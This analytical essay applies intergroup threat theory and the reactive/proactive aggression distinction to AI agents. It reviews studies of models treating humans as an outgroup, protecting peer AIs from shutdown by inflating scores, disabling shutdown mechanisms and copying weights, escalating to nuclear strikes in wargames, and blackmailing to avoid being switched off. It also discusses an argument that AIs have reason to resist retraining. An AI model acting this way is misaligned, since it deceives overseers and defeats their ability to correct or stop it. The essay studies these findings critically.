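Reasoning models acted selfishly in several of these studies. Two o1 models often free-rode, o4-mini was among the heavier users of the grid, and DeepSeek-R1 planned thefts while DeepSeek-V3 planned none. But Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not reasoning models, took as much from the hospitals as any other model. Extended reasoning may make a model more likely to find the selfish option, but models without it can also choose that option.

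GPT-4o is the hardest model to classify as peaceful or dangerous. It managed the lake better than any other model in 2024, never free-rode, and committed no violations in the main runs of the isolated town. But it also killed its starving neighbour more often than any other model, which the fishing test alone would not have revealed.

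## When does a sense of threat become hostility toward another group?

People can turn against another group before it has taken anything from them. A man who hears that refugees will settle in his town may resent them months before they arrive, because he expects to lose his job or to see the town's customs change. In 2000 the American psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan proposed what is now called intergroup threat theory to explain such cases. They argued that people become prejudiced against an outgroup, a group they don't see as their own, when they believe it endangers their own group, the ingroup.

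The threat can be realistic or symbolic. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to the group's safety, health, wealth or power, an idea the Stephans took from realistic conflict theory. The man's fear for his job is of this type even if no refugee ever applies for it. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to the group's values, beliefs or way of life.

### How a sense of threat develops

According to Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, people are more likely to feel threatened by another group if the groups have a bad history, if they already think badly of the other group, or if their dealings with its members have gone badly. Some people are also quicker to see threats than others. In their account, feeling threatened makes people afraid or angry and less able to think clearly, and it can lead them to discriminate or attack. The other group may then retaliate, which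 makes it look even more dangerous. But a threat sometimes prompts both sides to settle their differences instead.

In Indonesia, for example, Yotes and Croucher (2024) found in *An integrated threat theory analysis of latent tension* that a history of conflict between the groups strongly predicted native Indonesians' prejudice towards Chinese Indonesians, as did stereotypes and realistic threat.

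The Stephans had earlier studied intergroup anxiety, the expectation that meeting members of another group will go badly. A person may fear being insulted or assaulted, or worry about seeming prejudiced. Anxious people tend to avoid such meetings or cut them short, but some become excessively friendly, so anxiety does not always look like hostility.

The original theory treated intergroup anxiety and negative stereotypes as separate threats, alongside realistic and symbolic ones. A 2002 revision kept only realistic and symbolic threats. Someone who believes a group is violent already believes its members endanger other people's safety, so listing the stereotype separately would count the same fear twice. Anxiety likewise involves expecting harm, either to one's body or to one's sense of identity.

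### Perceived danger and actual danger

The Stephans focused on perceived threat because people act on what they believe, even when it is false. Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018), in *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, cite a German study in which the proportion of immigrants people believed there to be predicted hostile attitudes towards immigrants, but the actual proportion did not. They add that real hardship, such as a poor economy, can also worsen attitudes, because people blame it on the outgroup.

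People often decide together what counts as a danger. *The Intergroup and Intragroup Dynamics of Group Threat*, a research review, lists group discussion as one way members come to see a situation as threatening. A man who had not worried about refugees may start to worry after talking with neighbours who do.

An older sociological account, group threat theory, gives more weight to an outgroup's actual size. It holds that people feel more threatened by a larger outgroup and dislike it more. The theory draws on work by the American sociologists Herbert Blumer and Hubert Blalock in the 1950s and 1960s. Blumer thought that prejudice comes from a dominant group's sense of its proper position, including a belief that it is entitled to certain privileges and a fear that others want to take them. On this view, people might tolerate immigrants who work as cleaners in their offices but resent them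 if they apply for management jobs there.

Several studies support group threat theory's prediction that larger outgroups face more prejudice, but others do not, including Mikael Hjerm's *Do Numbers Really Count?* (2007). One likely reason is that people misjudge how large an outgroup is. Another is that a count of all foreign-born residents combines groups that locals fear with groups they hardly notice. A larger outgroup also gives people more chances to meet its members, which tends to reduce prejudice and could offset some of the added threat.

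### Evidence from surveys

Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006), in *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes*, conducted a meta-analysis of 95 samples. They found that five kinds of threat, including intergroup anxiety and negative stereotypes, were each associated with more negative attitudes towards the outgroup. Obaidi, Bergh and Dovidio (2025), in *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, report that the correlations for realistic and symbolic threats were between 0.40 and 0.45. A correlation of 0.40 means that differences in perceived threat statistically account for 16% of the variation in attitudes. That is a substantial link by the standards of social psychology, but Riek and his co-authors acknowledged that it might be an overestimate, and Obaidi and colleagues planned their own research on the assumption that the true effect was about half as large.

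*Prejudice and Feeling of Threat towards Syrian Refugees* reports similar correlations with prejudice, 0.38 for realistic threat and 0.40 for symbolic threat. But the two threats also had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Respondents who feared for their country's resources tended to fear for its culture too, so both sets of answers may partly reflect a general dislike of refugees.

The wording of some surveys makes this problem worse. Makashvili and colleagues cite a common item for measuring realistic threat, "Blacks have more economic power than they deserve in this country". Someone who disliked Black people could agree with it without feeling threatened by them. If the threat items and the prejudice items both measure prejudice, their scores will correlate.

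### Experiments that create a threat

Researchers can avoid this problem by making some participants feel threatened and comparing them with others. Makashvili and colleagues invented an ethnic group, the Abirians, and had 589 Georgian students read one of three newspaper articles about them. The realistic-threat article reported a United Nations plan to settle the Abirians in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and university places, raise taxes and possibly spread hepatitis C. The symbolic-threat article reported the same plan but described the Abirians as religiously mixed but mostly non-religious, and in favour of same-sex marriage. The third article described their history neutrally.

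The students then rated how far they would accept Abirians in various roles, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The table shows their average ratings, and higher numbers mean less acceptance.

| Article | As a spouse, boss or child's teacher | As a friend, neighbour, acquaintance, fellow passenger or resident of Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.82 | 1.68 |
| Realistic threat | 3.39 | 2.07 |
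| Symbolic threat | 3.47 | 2.22 |

Both threats raised the ratings by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect for a page of text. But the neutral article never mentioned that the Abirians might come to Georgia, and some students may have objected to any large resettlement, whether or not they thought it would harm them. Even the threatened students were, on average, willing to have Abirians as friends and neighbours.

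Victoria Esses and colleagues (1998) made a better comparison in an experiment with Canadian students. Each student read one of two editorials about a new group of immigrants, only one of which stressed that the immigrants were finding work although jobs were scarce. Students who read that editorial viewed the immigrants less favourably and were less willing to support programmes to help them.

In *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, Stephan, Renfro and colleagues (2005) described an immigrant group to participants as posing realistic threats, symbolic threats, both or neither. Attitudes were most negative when the group was described as posing both. In another of their experiments, descriptions that raised intergroup anxiety made participants think worse of foreign exchange students, and empathising with the students reduced this effect.

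These experiments make it likely that a sense of threat can cause dislike. They are weaker evidence about how strong or lasting the dislike is outside a classroom, since the participants mostly judged people they had just read about and would never meet.

### When prejudice comes first

Prejudice can also make a group look threatening. A homeowner who dislikes his new neighbours may say he is worried about crime because this sounds more respectable, and he may come to believe it. If someone shows him that crime has fallen, he may start worrying about house prices instead. The 2002 revision of the Stephans' theory describes the model as ultimately circular, since prejudice can add to the sense of threat that produced it.

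*Group position and the genesis of threat*, a conference paper from August 2026, reverses the theory's causal path. It criticises the theory for not explaining how a perception of threat develops, or why the importance of each type of threat varies so much between countries and target groups. The paper builds on Blumer's idea that dominant groups defend a position they consider theirs.

The experiments do not settle this dispute. They show that new information about a danger can create dislike of an unfamiliar group, but most real prejudice concerns groups people have heard about since childhood. To test whether dislike can also create a sense of threat, researchers could lead people to dislike an invented group for some harmless reason, such as its ugly music, and then ask whether its arrival would put their jobs at risk. If they became more worried about their jobs, dislike alone would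 have caused the worry.

### Power, identification and contact

Weaker groups tend to see more threats, because stronger groups have more ways to harm them. In a 2001 Canadian study, Native Canadians felt more threatened by White Canadians than White Canadians did by them. But the Stephans and their co-authors expect powerful groups to react more strongly when they do feel threatened, because they have more to lose and greater means to respond. It is therefore hard to predict how a powerful group will react to a threat from how calm it usually is. The meta-analysis by Riek and co-authors also found that some of the links between threat and attitudes depended on the outgroup's status.

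People who identify strongly with their group should be more easily threatened, because they take a danger to the group more personally. *Social identity threat across group status* examined ethnic majorities and minorities in Turkey and the United Kingdom. In every group, people who felt that others devalued their identity scored higher on collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and doesn't get the recognition it deserves. They were no more satisfied with belonging to their group. People who scored higher on collective narcissism were also more biased against outgroups. These are correlations, so people who already believed that their group was exceptional may have been quicker to feel devalued.

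People's values affect which threats they react to. In the Georgian experiment, symbolic threat raised the very religious students' ratings for the closer roles by 0.59 points and had no detectable effect on the least religious. Realistic threat had an effect of 0.58 points among the least religious students and none detectable among the most religious. The two findings of no effect are doubtful, though, because the researchers appear to have compared each threat with the other two articles combined. A strong reaction to one threat could therefore have hidden a weaker reaction to the other.

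Friendly contact usually reduces prejudice. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) combined 713 samples from 515 studies, far more than the meta-analysis of threat. In 94% of the samples, people who had more contact with an outgroup were less prejudiced. But the average correlation was only about −0.21, which means contact accounted for less than 5% of the differences in prejudice between people. The more rigorous studies found larger effects, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because tolerant people seek contact.

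Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues point out that earlier reviews of this research did not cover the full range of contact, from good to bad. They also argue that good and bad meetings affect whether people seek more contact. Someone who enjoys a neighbour's company will probably visit again and may correct a mistaken first impression, but someone the neighbour insulted may stay away and never learn that the neighbour was having a bad day.

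### Dislike, avoidance, exclusion and violence

People can respond to a sense of threat in very different ways, and evidence about one response does not necessarily apply to another. Most of the evidence is about dislike, avoidance and support for exclusion.

People's avoidance of another group can change while their dislike of it stays the same. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme* reports that, as people in the United Kingdom became less worried about the disease, they avoided outgroups less but were no less prejudiced against them. This would make sense if they had kept their distance mainly to avoid infection.

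People can support excluding a group without disliking it. In research on refugees in Germany, people who worried about whether refugees would receive proper care were particularly likely to support restrictive policies, although this worry aroused little emotion. In other cases, fear seems to weaken people's support for the other group's rights. *At the roots of attribution of human rights to migrants* reports an experiment in which the average rating for migrants' human rights was 4.93 without a threat, 4.74 with a symbolic threat and 4.60 with a realistic one. Participants still granted migrants most of these rights. The symbolic threat worried them at least as much as the realistic one but reduced the rating less, so the amount of fear does not by itself determine how much their support for these rights falls.

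Violence is much harder to study. Obaidi and colleagues tried to observe an escalating conflict by passing reports of hostility back and forth between 349 non-Muslim and 245 Muslim Danes. Half of the non-Muslims first read an exaggerated summary of earlier findings that some Muslims in Scandinavia supported violence. The others read about the importance of wearing glasses while driving. All of them then rated statements such as "If nothing else helps, I'm prepared to use violence to defend non-Muslim Danes."

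The researchers next told half of the Muslim participants how the non-Muslims had reacted, and asked them about violence in defence of Muslims. Months later they repeated the exchange with those still willing to take part. Non-Muslims who read about Muslim hostility expressed more violent intentions than the comparison group, and their violent intentions rose again after the second report. The first report made no detectable difference among Muslims. The gap between the two Muslim groups widened by the second round, but in the main analysis neither group's own change was statistically significant.

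The experiment is therefore fair evidence of a spiral on one side and weak evidence on the other. More than half of each sample dropped out before the second round, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The participants were also a poor stand-in for people who commit violence, since their first-round scores averaged 2.27 and 2.44 on a seven-point scale, and the most common answer was the lowest possible. The statements were about defence, so someone who agreed with them might be prepared to fight without wishing the other group harm.

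### What would count as a perceived threat in an AI agent?

This theory would apply to an AI agent only if the agent had something like a group identity, had something to lose, and judged that another group endangered it. None of these requires the agent to feel fear, but each should affect its behaviour.

The agent's use of the word "we" is poor evidence of a group identity, because it learned the word from people, who mostly use it for people. How the agent treats others would be better evidence. Suppose two strangers with equally good credentials, one human and one AI, ask the email agent for the same confidential file. If the agent consistently trusted the AI more in such requests, this would suggest that it counts AI systems as its ingroup. But it might instead identify with the company, including the human staff. A threat from outside could then make it more protective of the people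 it works with.

The agent can face threats that don't endanger its existence. A realistic threat could be the loss of its access to the company's accounts, and a symbolic threat could be a plan to retrain it with different values. If the agent neglects its assigned work to keep its access, that is better evidence that the access matters to it than a written statement that it would like to keep it, because the agent gives up nothing by writing the statement.

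An AI agent's judgement of danger should depend on what it believes. A false report of a shutdown should affect it as much as a true one if it believes the report, while a real shutdown that it mistakes for routine maintenance should not affect it. To become hostile toward people as a group, it would also have to attribute the danger to the group, not only to the manager who ordered its replacement. It might then obstruct clerks and customers who had no part in the decision.

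An AI agent could meet all of these conditions without feeling hostile, and might only back up its files in case people interfered with its work. If it mistook a harmless email for a threat, that might be because it had learned from fiction to expect people to destroy their machines. Correcting its mistake about the email would not remove that expectation.

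## Do language models treat humans as an outgroup or a threat?

Language models learn the word "we" from text written by people, where it mostly refers to some group of humans. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 56 models by having them complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Almost all the base models, and some of the models with further training, linked the ingroup with good things and the outgroup with bad ones about as strongly as people do. Selecting training text more carefully and fine-tuning on instructions both reduced the bias.

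This is good evidence that models learn how people talk about "us" and "them". But a base model that continues "We are" is writing as some human, perhaps a football supporter or a party member, and the outgroup is other humans. Humans could become the outgroup only if the model applied the same pattern when "we" meant AI systems, including itself.

### Points for classmates

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* with a version of Tajfel's minimal group task, using 64 agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the first condition, they split the agents at random into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table, and received no points from its own choice. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower columns favoured the first. In one table, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while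 column 1 gave 18 to the first and 6 to the second.

In the second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and Wang and colleagues told them that the other group was entirely human. In two more conditions, they planted a false belief that these humans were not real, either in the agent's profile or in its memory. The results below are the average columns agents chose when one recipient came from each group and the agent's own group was in the favoured position. The three rows differ roughly in how much the outgroup lost for each point the ingroup gained.

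| Outgroup's loss per point gained | Other group: agents | Other group: humans | Humans, false belief in profile | Humans, false belief in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.53 | 6.34 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.38 | 3.05 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.16 | 2.82 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages stayed between 6.4 and 7.5. The agents therefore favoured their own group over other agents, and in the middle row they gave about 15 points to a member of their own group and 9 to an outsider. When they believed the outsiders were human, the gap almost disappeared.

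Wang and colleagues describe the agents' bias as both derogation of the outgroup and favouritism toward the ingroup, but their allocation tables can't separate the two, because every column that took more from the outgroup also gave more to the ingroup. The boys in Tajfel's experiments sometimes accepted fewer points for their own group to put it further ahead of the other. These agents never had that option.

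A preference for larger totals may also explain the size of the bias in the last row. In that table, the equal column left both recipients with −2 points, while column 1 gave them 5 points between them. An agent that preferred a larger total had a reason to avoid the equal column, and the group labels may only have determined which side it favoured. This can't explain the bias in the first row, where favouring one side reduced the total.

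A bigger problem is that the agents were playing boarding-school pupils, not AI systems. Their profiles gave them names, hobbies and personalities, and one agent explained that it wanted to support "my classmate in Group A". Tajfel's participants were schoolboys too, so the model may have recognised his famous experiment and reproduced its result. Even if it didn't, the agents' choices show how the model predicts pupils would behave.

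### Does a norm towards humans hold the bias back?

Wang and colleagues think the model absorbed a bias against outgroups from human text and also learned a norm of treating humans fairly. On their account, the norm restrains the bias only while the agent believes it is dealing with humans.

The planted beliefs are the best evidence for this, since the bias returned in all three tables once the agents had a reason to think nobody was human. But the false statement in the profile shifted choices by only about half a column to one column, and its effect faded over the trials. The false belief in memory had a stronger effect, producing a bias at least as large as the one between agents in two of the tables. If belief alone controlled the norm, telling the agents outright that nobody was real should have done more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents reconsidered, because each trial still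 described the other group as human.

The word "human" might also have made the agents fair by signaling that the researchers were studying how AI treats people, since a schoolchild wouldn't normally be told that the pupils in another group are human. In that case, the model was behaving well because it detected a test. Or the model may have been responding to whether real people would lose points, which wouldn't require a special norm about humans.

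Researchers could distinguish these explanations by describing the other group as real AI systems with something to lose. If the agents treated those systems as fairly as they treat humans, concern about real consequences would explain the result. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a base model. If post-training teaches the norm, a base model should discriminate against humans about as much as against agents.

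Wang and colleagues also claim that the bias persists when agents are unsure whether someone is human. Their experiments don't test this directly, because the researchers had deliberately introduced the doubt in every condition where the bias returned. An agent that became unsure on its own might not show the bias. This matters in practice because an agent answering customer emails often can't tell whether a person or another program wrote them.

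### A preference for AI-written text

A model can put people at a disadvantage without information about who belongs to which group. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, later published in *PNAS*), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between items such as products and academic papers based on written descriptions. The models tended to choose items described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over items described by people. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents that make purchasing or funding decisions may discriminate against humans in general.

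The models were choosing between texts, though, and may have preferred the AI-written descriptions because these were clearer or closer to the style that post-training rewards. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined the same study's results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over other models' writing. This counts against the idea that each model recognises and favours itself. Models could still favour AI systems in general, but a shared preference for a certain style of prose is a simpler explanation.

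A better test of loyalty would be to tell the model that a person wrote the AI's description and that an AI wrote the person's. If the model chose the description labelled as the AI's, it would be favouring AI authors. If it chose the one the AI actually wrote, it would be responding to style, and a human seller could solve the problem by having a model write the advertisement, though people who couldn't or wouldn't do this would still lose business.

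### Protecting another AI from shutdown

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied a more direct conflict between an AI system and the people in charge of it. They asked a model to evaluate another AI, or to manage files that included the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a model). If the model did its job properly, the other AI would be shut down or deleted, and nobody asked the model to prevent this.

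Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all seven models in the study sometimes protected another AI, which the researchers called a peer. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some inflated the peer's scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server.

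Google's models had the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a record of working well with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would lead to the shutdown, called it unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

The models gave some protection even to peers that had been uncooperative, but Kahn reports that they protected trusted collaborators significantly more. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, but their sizes were less consistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash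 again, so the 99.7% figure may not describe the model people use now.

If the models were loyal to AI systems as a group, they would protect an AI more than a human in the same position. The replication tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who had the same record of past collaboration and would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates of protection for AI peers and human employees did not differ significantly. This is the best evidence against solidarity among AIs, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The two harms are also hard to compare, because a dismissed employee can look for another job.

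Reluctance to harm a colleague fits these results better than a general dislike of deletion. A dislike of deletion would explain why models protected even peers they had got on badly with, but not why they tried harder after a good working relationship, or why they shielded employees whom nobody was going to delete. Post-training may have encouraged this reluctance, since developers teach models to avoid harm and a model may apply the lesson too broadly. Claude's constitution also says, as Kahn points out, that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models.

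Role-play is harder to rule out. The scenarios resemble a story in which a trusted partner's survival depends on the hero's next decision, and some of the models' reasoning reads like fiction. For example, one concern in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning was that its own shutdown would leave the other AI without a partner. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. Potter's team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's weights. That makes it less likely that the behaviour depends on artificial software, but the threatened peer was still invented.

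The models' written reasoning gives only limited evidence of why they misbehaved. In 99% of the replication's transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning recognised a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. So it had not misunderstood the task, but a model playing a character in a story would also explain why it broke the rules. More reasoning increased weight copying in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. If a single motive drove all three models, one might expect more reasoning to affect them in the same way.

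The replication also mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took unauthorised steps to help one another. Agents with the same task have a reason to cooperate even if they don't care about other AI systems, so the incident isn't strong evidence of loyalty either.

Brewer's distinction between favouring one's own group and hating another applies here too. In these experiments the models deceived or disobeyed people to protect someone else, and nothing in the reported results suggests that they tried to punish anyone for ordering the shutdown.

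### Playing a national leader

Threat theory predicts hostility when a group believes it is in danger, and researchers have often studied how models respond to danger by simulating international crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames between invented countries. Most of the models escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, but later experiments have produced more alarming results.

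Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

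In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of the crises may have contributed to the change. The change looks more like calculation than anger, because restraint would have meant certain defeat once time ran out.

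These games provide weak evidence about an AI's attitude to humans. The model was playing a human leader who defended one human population against another, so nothing in the game threatened AI systems. Payne also assigned each leader a temperament, and one was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic" and willing to take risks. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool, but Gemini was playing the unpredictable leader at the time. Claude wrote something very similar in the same role.

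The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that made concessions would probably have lost, regardless of its disposition toward nuclear war.

Payne replies that all three models received the same roles and still behaved very differently. He is right that the roles didn't fully determine their behavior. But comparing how models play a role doesn't show which of them would behave that way outside it, just as comparing actors' performances of Macbeth doesn't show which actor is likely to commit murder.

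*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the role matters. Eight models advised real countries in crisis scenarios written by international relations experts, with different countries placed in otherwise identical situations. Depending on the model, an average of 8% to 23% of responses chose a nuclear threat or strike. Seven of the eight models did so most often when advising North Korea. The danger was the same for every country, so the models were apparently fitting their advice to what they knew or assumed about each government.

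Jensen and colleagues also made the threat more severe by adding a sentence that said the country's survival was in danger, and three models chose nuclear options more often. But they added a second sentence at the same time that raised a nuclear strike as a possible response, and that suggestion may have had more effect than the threat.

The models' choices were not very stable either. When the researchers asked each question five times, they got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The crisis is equally dangerous in both languages, so a model with a settled attitude to threats should have reacted similarly.

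### A test of threat from humans

None of these experiments varied how much humans threatened an AI agent while keeping its goals the same. Wang and colleagues varied whether the other group was human, but that group posed no threat. Potter's team put an AI in danger and varied how friendly that AI had been. In Payne's work, the threats came from a rival country.

Researchers could adapt the experiments in which people read a newspaper article about an unfamiliar group of immigrants. The company's email agent might find a news report in its inbox before starting its usual work. In one version, a foreign government plans to delete thousands of AI systems. In another, an AI system running a foreign data centre plans to delete them, and in a third, nobody plans to delete any. The news would not affect the agent's own job or how long it keeps running, so the agent would have no practical reason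 to obstruct anyone.

The researchers would then have strangers, some human and some AI, ask the agent for help. None would have any connection with the planned deletions. If the agent became less helpful to people or more suspicious of them only after reading about the human plan, it would be treating humans as a threatening group. If it became equally suspicious of everyone, the report might just have made it more cautious.

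No change at all would be harder to interpret, because the model might not identify with other AI systems or might have recognised the test. To check whether the report was alarming enough to affect anyone, the researchers could rewrite it so that the government threatened an ethnic minority, then have the model answer the same requests as a member of that minority. If the model reacted strongly in that role but not as itself, it would have learned the human pattern without applying it to its own situation.

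## Is aggression one thing or two, and which kind could an AI show?

GPT-4o killed its starving neighbour in the grid-world experiment and took energy that it needed to stay alive, which psychologists would call instrumental, or proactive, aggression. At Robbers Cave, the Rattlers told the Eagles to crawl for their stolen knives. This looks more like reactive aggression, which comes from anger or fear, because the Rattlers stood to gain nothing except seeing their rivals crawl.

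Psychologists disagree about whether angry and calm aggression are two kinds of behaviour. This matters for AI because, if they are, training a model not to act angrily might do nothing to stop it from harming people calmly.

### Where the distinction came from

The idea of reactive aggression grew out of frustration-aggression theory, which holds that people become aggressive when something blocks them from reaching a goal. The American psychologist Leonard Berkowitz later argued that frustration leads to aggression because it is unpleasant, so other unpleasant experiences can lead to aggression too. According to *Development of Aggression Subtypes from Childhood to Adolescence*, researchers have mostly explained reactive aggression through Berkowitz's work and proactive aggression through social learning theory, in which people learn to hurt others because it gets them what they want.

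Kenneth Dodge and John Coie applied the distinction to children. Suppose a ball hits a boy in the back. He may assume someone threw it at him on purpose, and punch the nearest child. Another boy may realise it was an accident and punch the child anyway to get the ball. *Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Children and Adolescents* reports that reactively aggressive children are more likely to see hostile intentions in ambiguous situations, while proactively aggressive children expect aggression to get them what they want. Other children often reject or bully the reactive ones, but the proactive ones often show leadership and a sense of humour.

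One of the two boys misreads what happened, while the other reads it correctly but has too favorable a view of hitting people. The psychologists Smith and Mackie write that the habit of seeing hostile intent contributes strongly to hostile aggression but has no effect on instrumental aggression.

### Wrangham's account of human evolution

In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2018) argues that evolution changed the two kinds separately. He says people are much less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, but share their high tendency towards proactive aggression. In his view, this settles an old dispute about human nature, because it means followers of Rousseau are right that people seldom lash out, and followers of Hobbes that people are very capable of planned violence.

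Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, compares the decline of reactive aggression in humans to the taming of animals. Breeders who selected foxes and mink only for docility also produced other features common in domesticated mammals, and human fossils from about 300,000 years ago already show some similar features, such as shorter faces and smaller teeth. He proposes that language allowed weaker men to conspire to kill a bully. Over many generations, these killings would have removed the men who were quickest to fight but left the capacity for planned killing, since the executioners depended on it.

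This explanation is ingenious but speculative, and Wrangham acknowledges that nobody knows when language became good enough for such plots. He also has evidence from living animals. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), he said that both kinds of aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. He told The Ecologist, in *The evolution of human aggression*, that signals from one kind can inhibit the other in cats.

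Developers also select for docility when they train a model to stay patient with rude users. A neural network has none of a cat's brain circuits, so we can't infer how a model works inside from this biology. But if Wrangham is right about people, a species can become very even-tempered and remain dangerous, and the same could be true of an AI.

### The case for dropping the distinction

In *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?*, Bushman and Anderson (2001) argued that psychologists should stop dividing human aggression into these two kinds. They accepted that the distinction captures important features of aggression in other animals, so Wrangham's evidence from rats and cats doesn't contradict their argument.

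One of their objections is that the distinction mixes up why people hurt someone with how they decide to do it. Researchers tend to describe reactive aggression as impulsive and instrumental aggression as planned. But a man who spends a year planning to ruin the colleague who humiliated him is both angry and methodical. An experienced mugger may hit a victim without thinking, although he only wants the wallet.

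They also object that a single act can have several motives. Someone who punches a rival in front of friends may be furious and also want to look tough. *All aggression is instrumental* (2017) goes further and argues that even snapping at someone in anger can serve a purpose, such as restoring one's pride after a slight. This is probably true, but if restoring pride counts as a purpose, almost any deliberate act is instrumental and the label is of little use. It is still useful to ask what would have satisfied the attacker, because an apology might satisfy someone with injured pride but not a mugger.

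Anderson and Bushman proposed a general aggression model instead of dividing aggression into two kinds. In their model, a person's character and situation influence aggression by changing the person's thoughts, feelings and physical arousal, so an insult and the prospect of a reward can both contribute to the same punch.

### What still tells the two apart

There would be little point in measuring reactive and proactive aggression separately if people who often showed one nearly always showed the other. Older questionnaires found that the two were highly correlated in children, but this was partly because of how the questions were worded. *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?* explains that they asked whether a child "hits when angry" and whether the child "hits for fun". A child who hits a lot will score highly on both, whatever the reason. Newer questionnaires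 that separate the motive from the amount of hitting found low correlations that were not statistically significant.

This answers part of Bushman and Anderson's case, but it suggests only that the motives are distinct, not that people divide neatly into reactive and proactive types. *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach* (Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela, 2022) studied 231 juvenile offenders and 321 other young people in Spain. In both samples, it found a group with little aggression, a group with moderate reactive aggression and a group with both kinds, which had the most severe problems. It found no group that was only proactively aggressive.

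The evidence therefore supports measuring the two kinds of aggression on separate scales, so that a person or an act can score high on both, one or neither. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* recommends this approach, and it suits AI better than classifying each case as one kind or the other.

*Honor in the Wild* quotes Wrangham's definition of proactive aggression as an attack that aims at a reward "rather than an effort to remove the source of fear or threat". By this definition, an AI that blackmails a manager to stop him switching it off isn't being proactive, because it is removing a threat. Yet it may have planned the blackmail carefully, with nothing in its internal activity that works like anger or fear. The more useful test is whether the threat provoked the blackmail or was merely a problem for the AI to solve.

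### Two routes to harm by an AI

A model would show reactive aggression only if it had learned that provocation leads to retaliation and applied that pattern to itself. The provocation could be an insult, or just obstruction if frustration alone is enough. A model may also learn to assume hostile intent. For example, an agent trained on thousands of stories about treacherous employers could mistake a curt email about a server migration for an attack.

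Impulsiveness would be a poor sign of this route. A model could reason for several pages about how a manager wronged it and then retaliate, like the man who spends a year on his revenge. A model that responds at once may just be repeating a tactic that training rewarded.

Instrumental aggression requires much less. The AI must have a goal, a person must be in the way, and the AI must judge that harming the person would help. The AI may learn from human text that blackmail works, but it doesn't need to have learned grudges. It could act this way even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no human motive survives training in a usable form.

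### A conflict without hatred

Two parties can end up trying to destroy each other even though neither wishes the other harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this can happen between people and future AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals their owners don't share, and are powerful enough to have some chance against people but not a certain win. They say their model does not depend on an AI's mental states.

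They argue that companies will want to retrain or switch off some AIs for ordinary business reasons. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The law treats the AI as property and will back the company. The AI cannot achieve its current goals if it is switched off or retrained to have different ones, so it has a reason to resist. Their model counts any attempt to stop the other side from pursuing its goals as an attack, including a routine software replacement.

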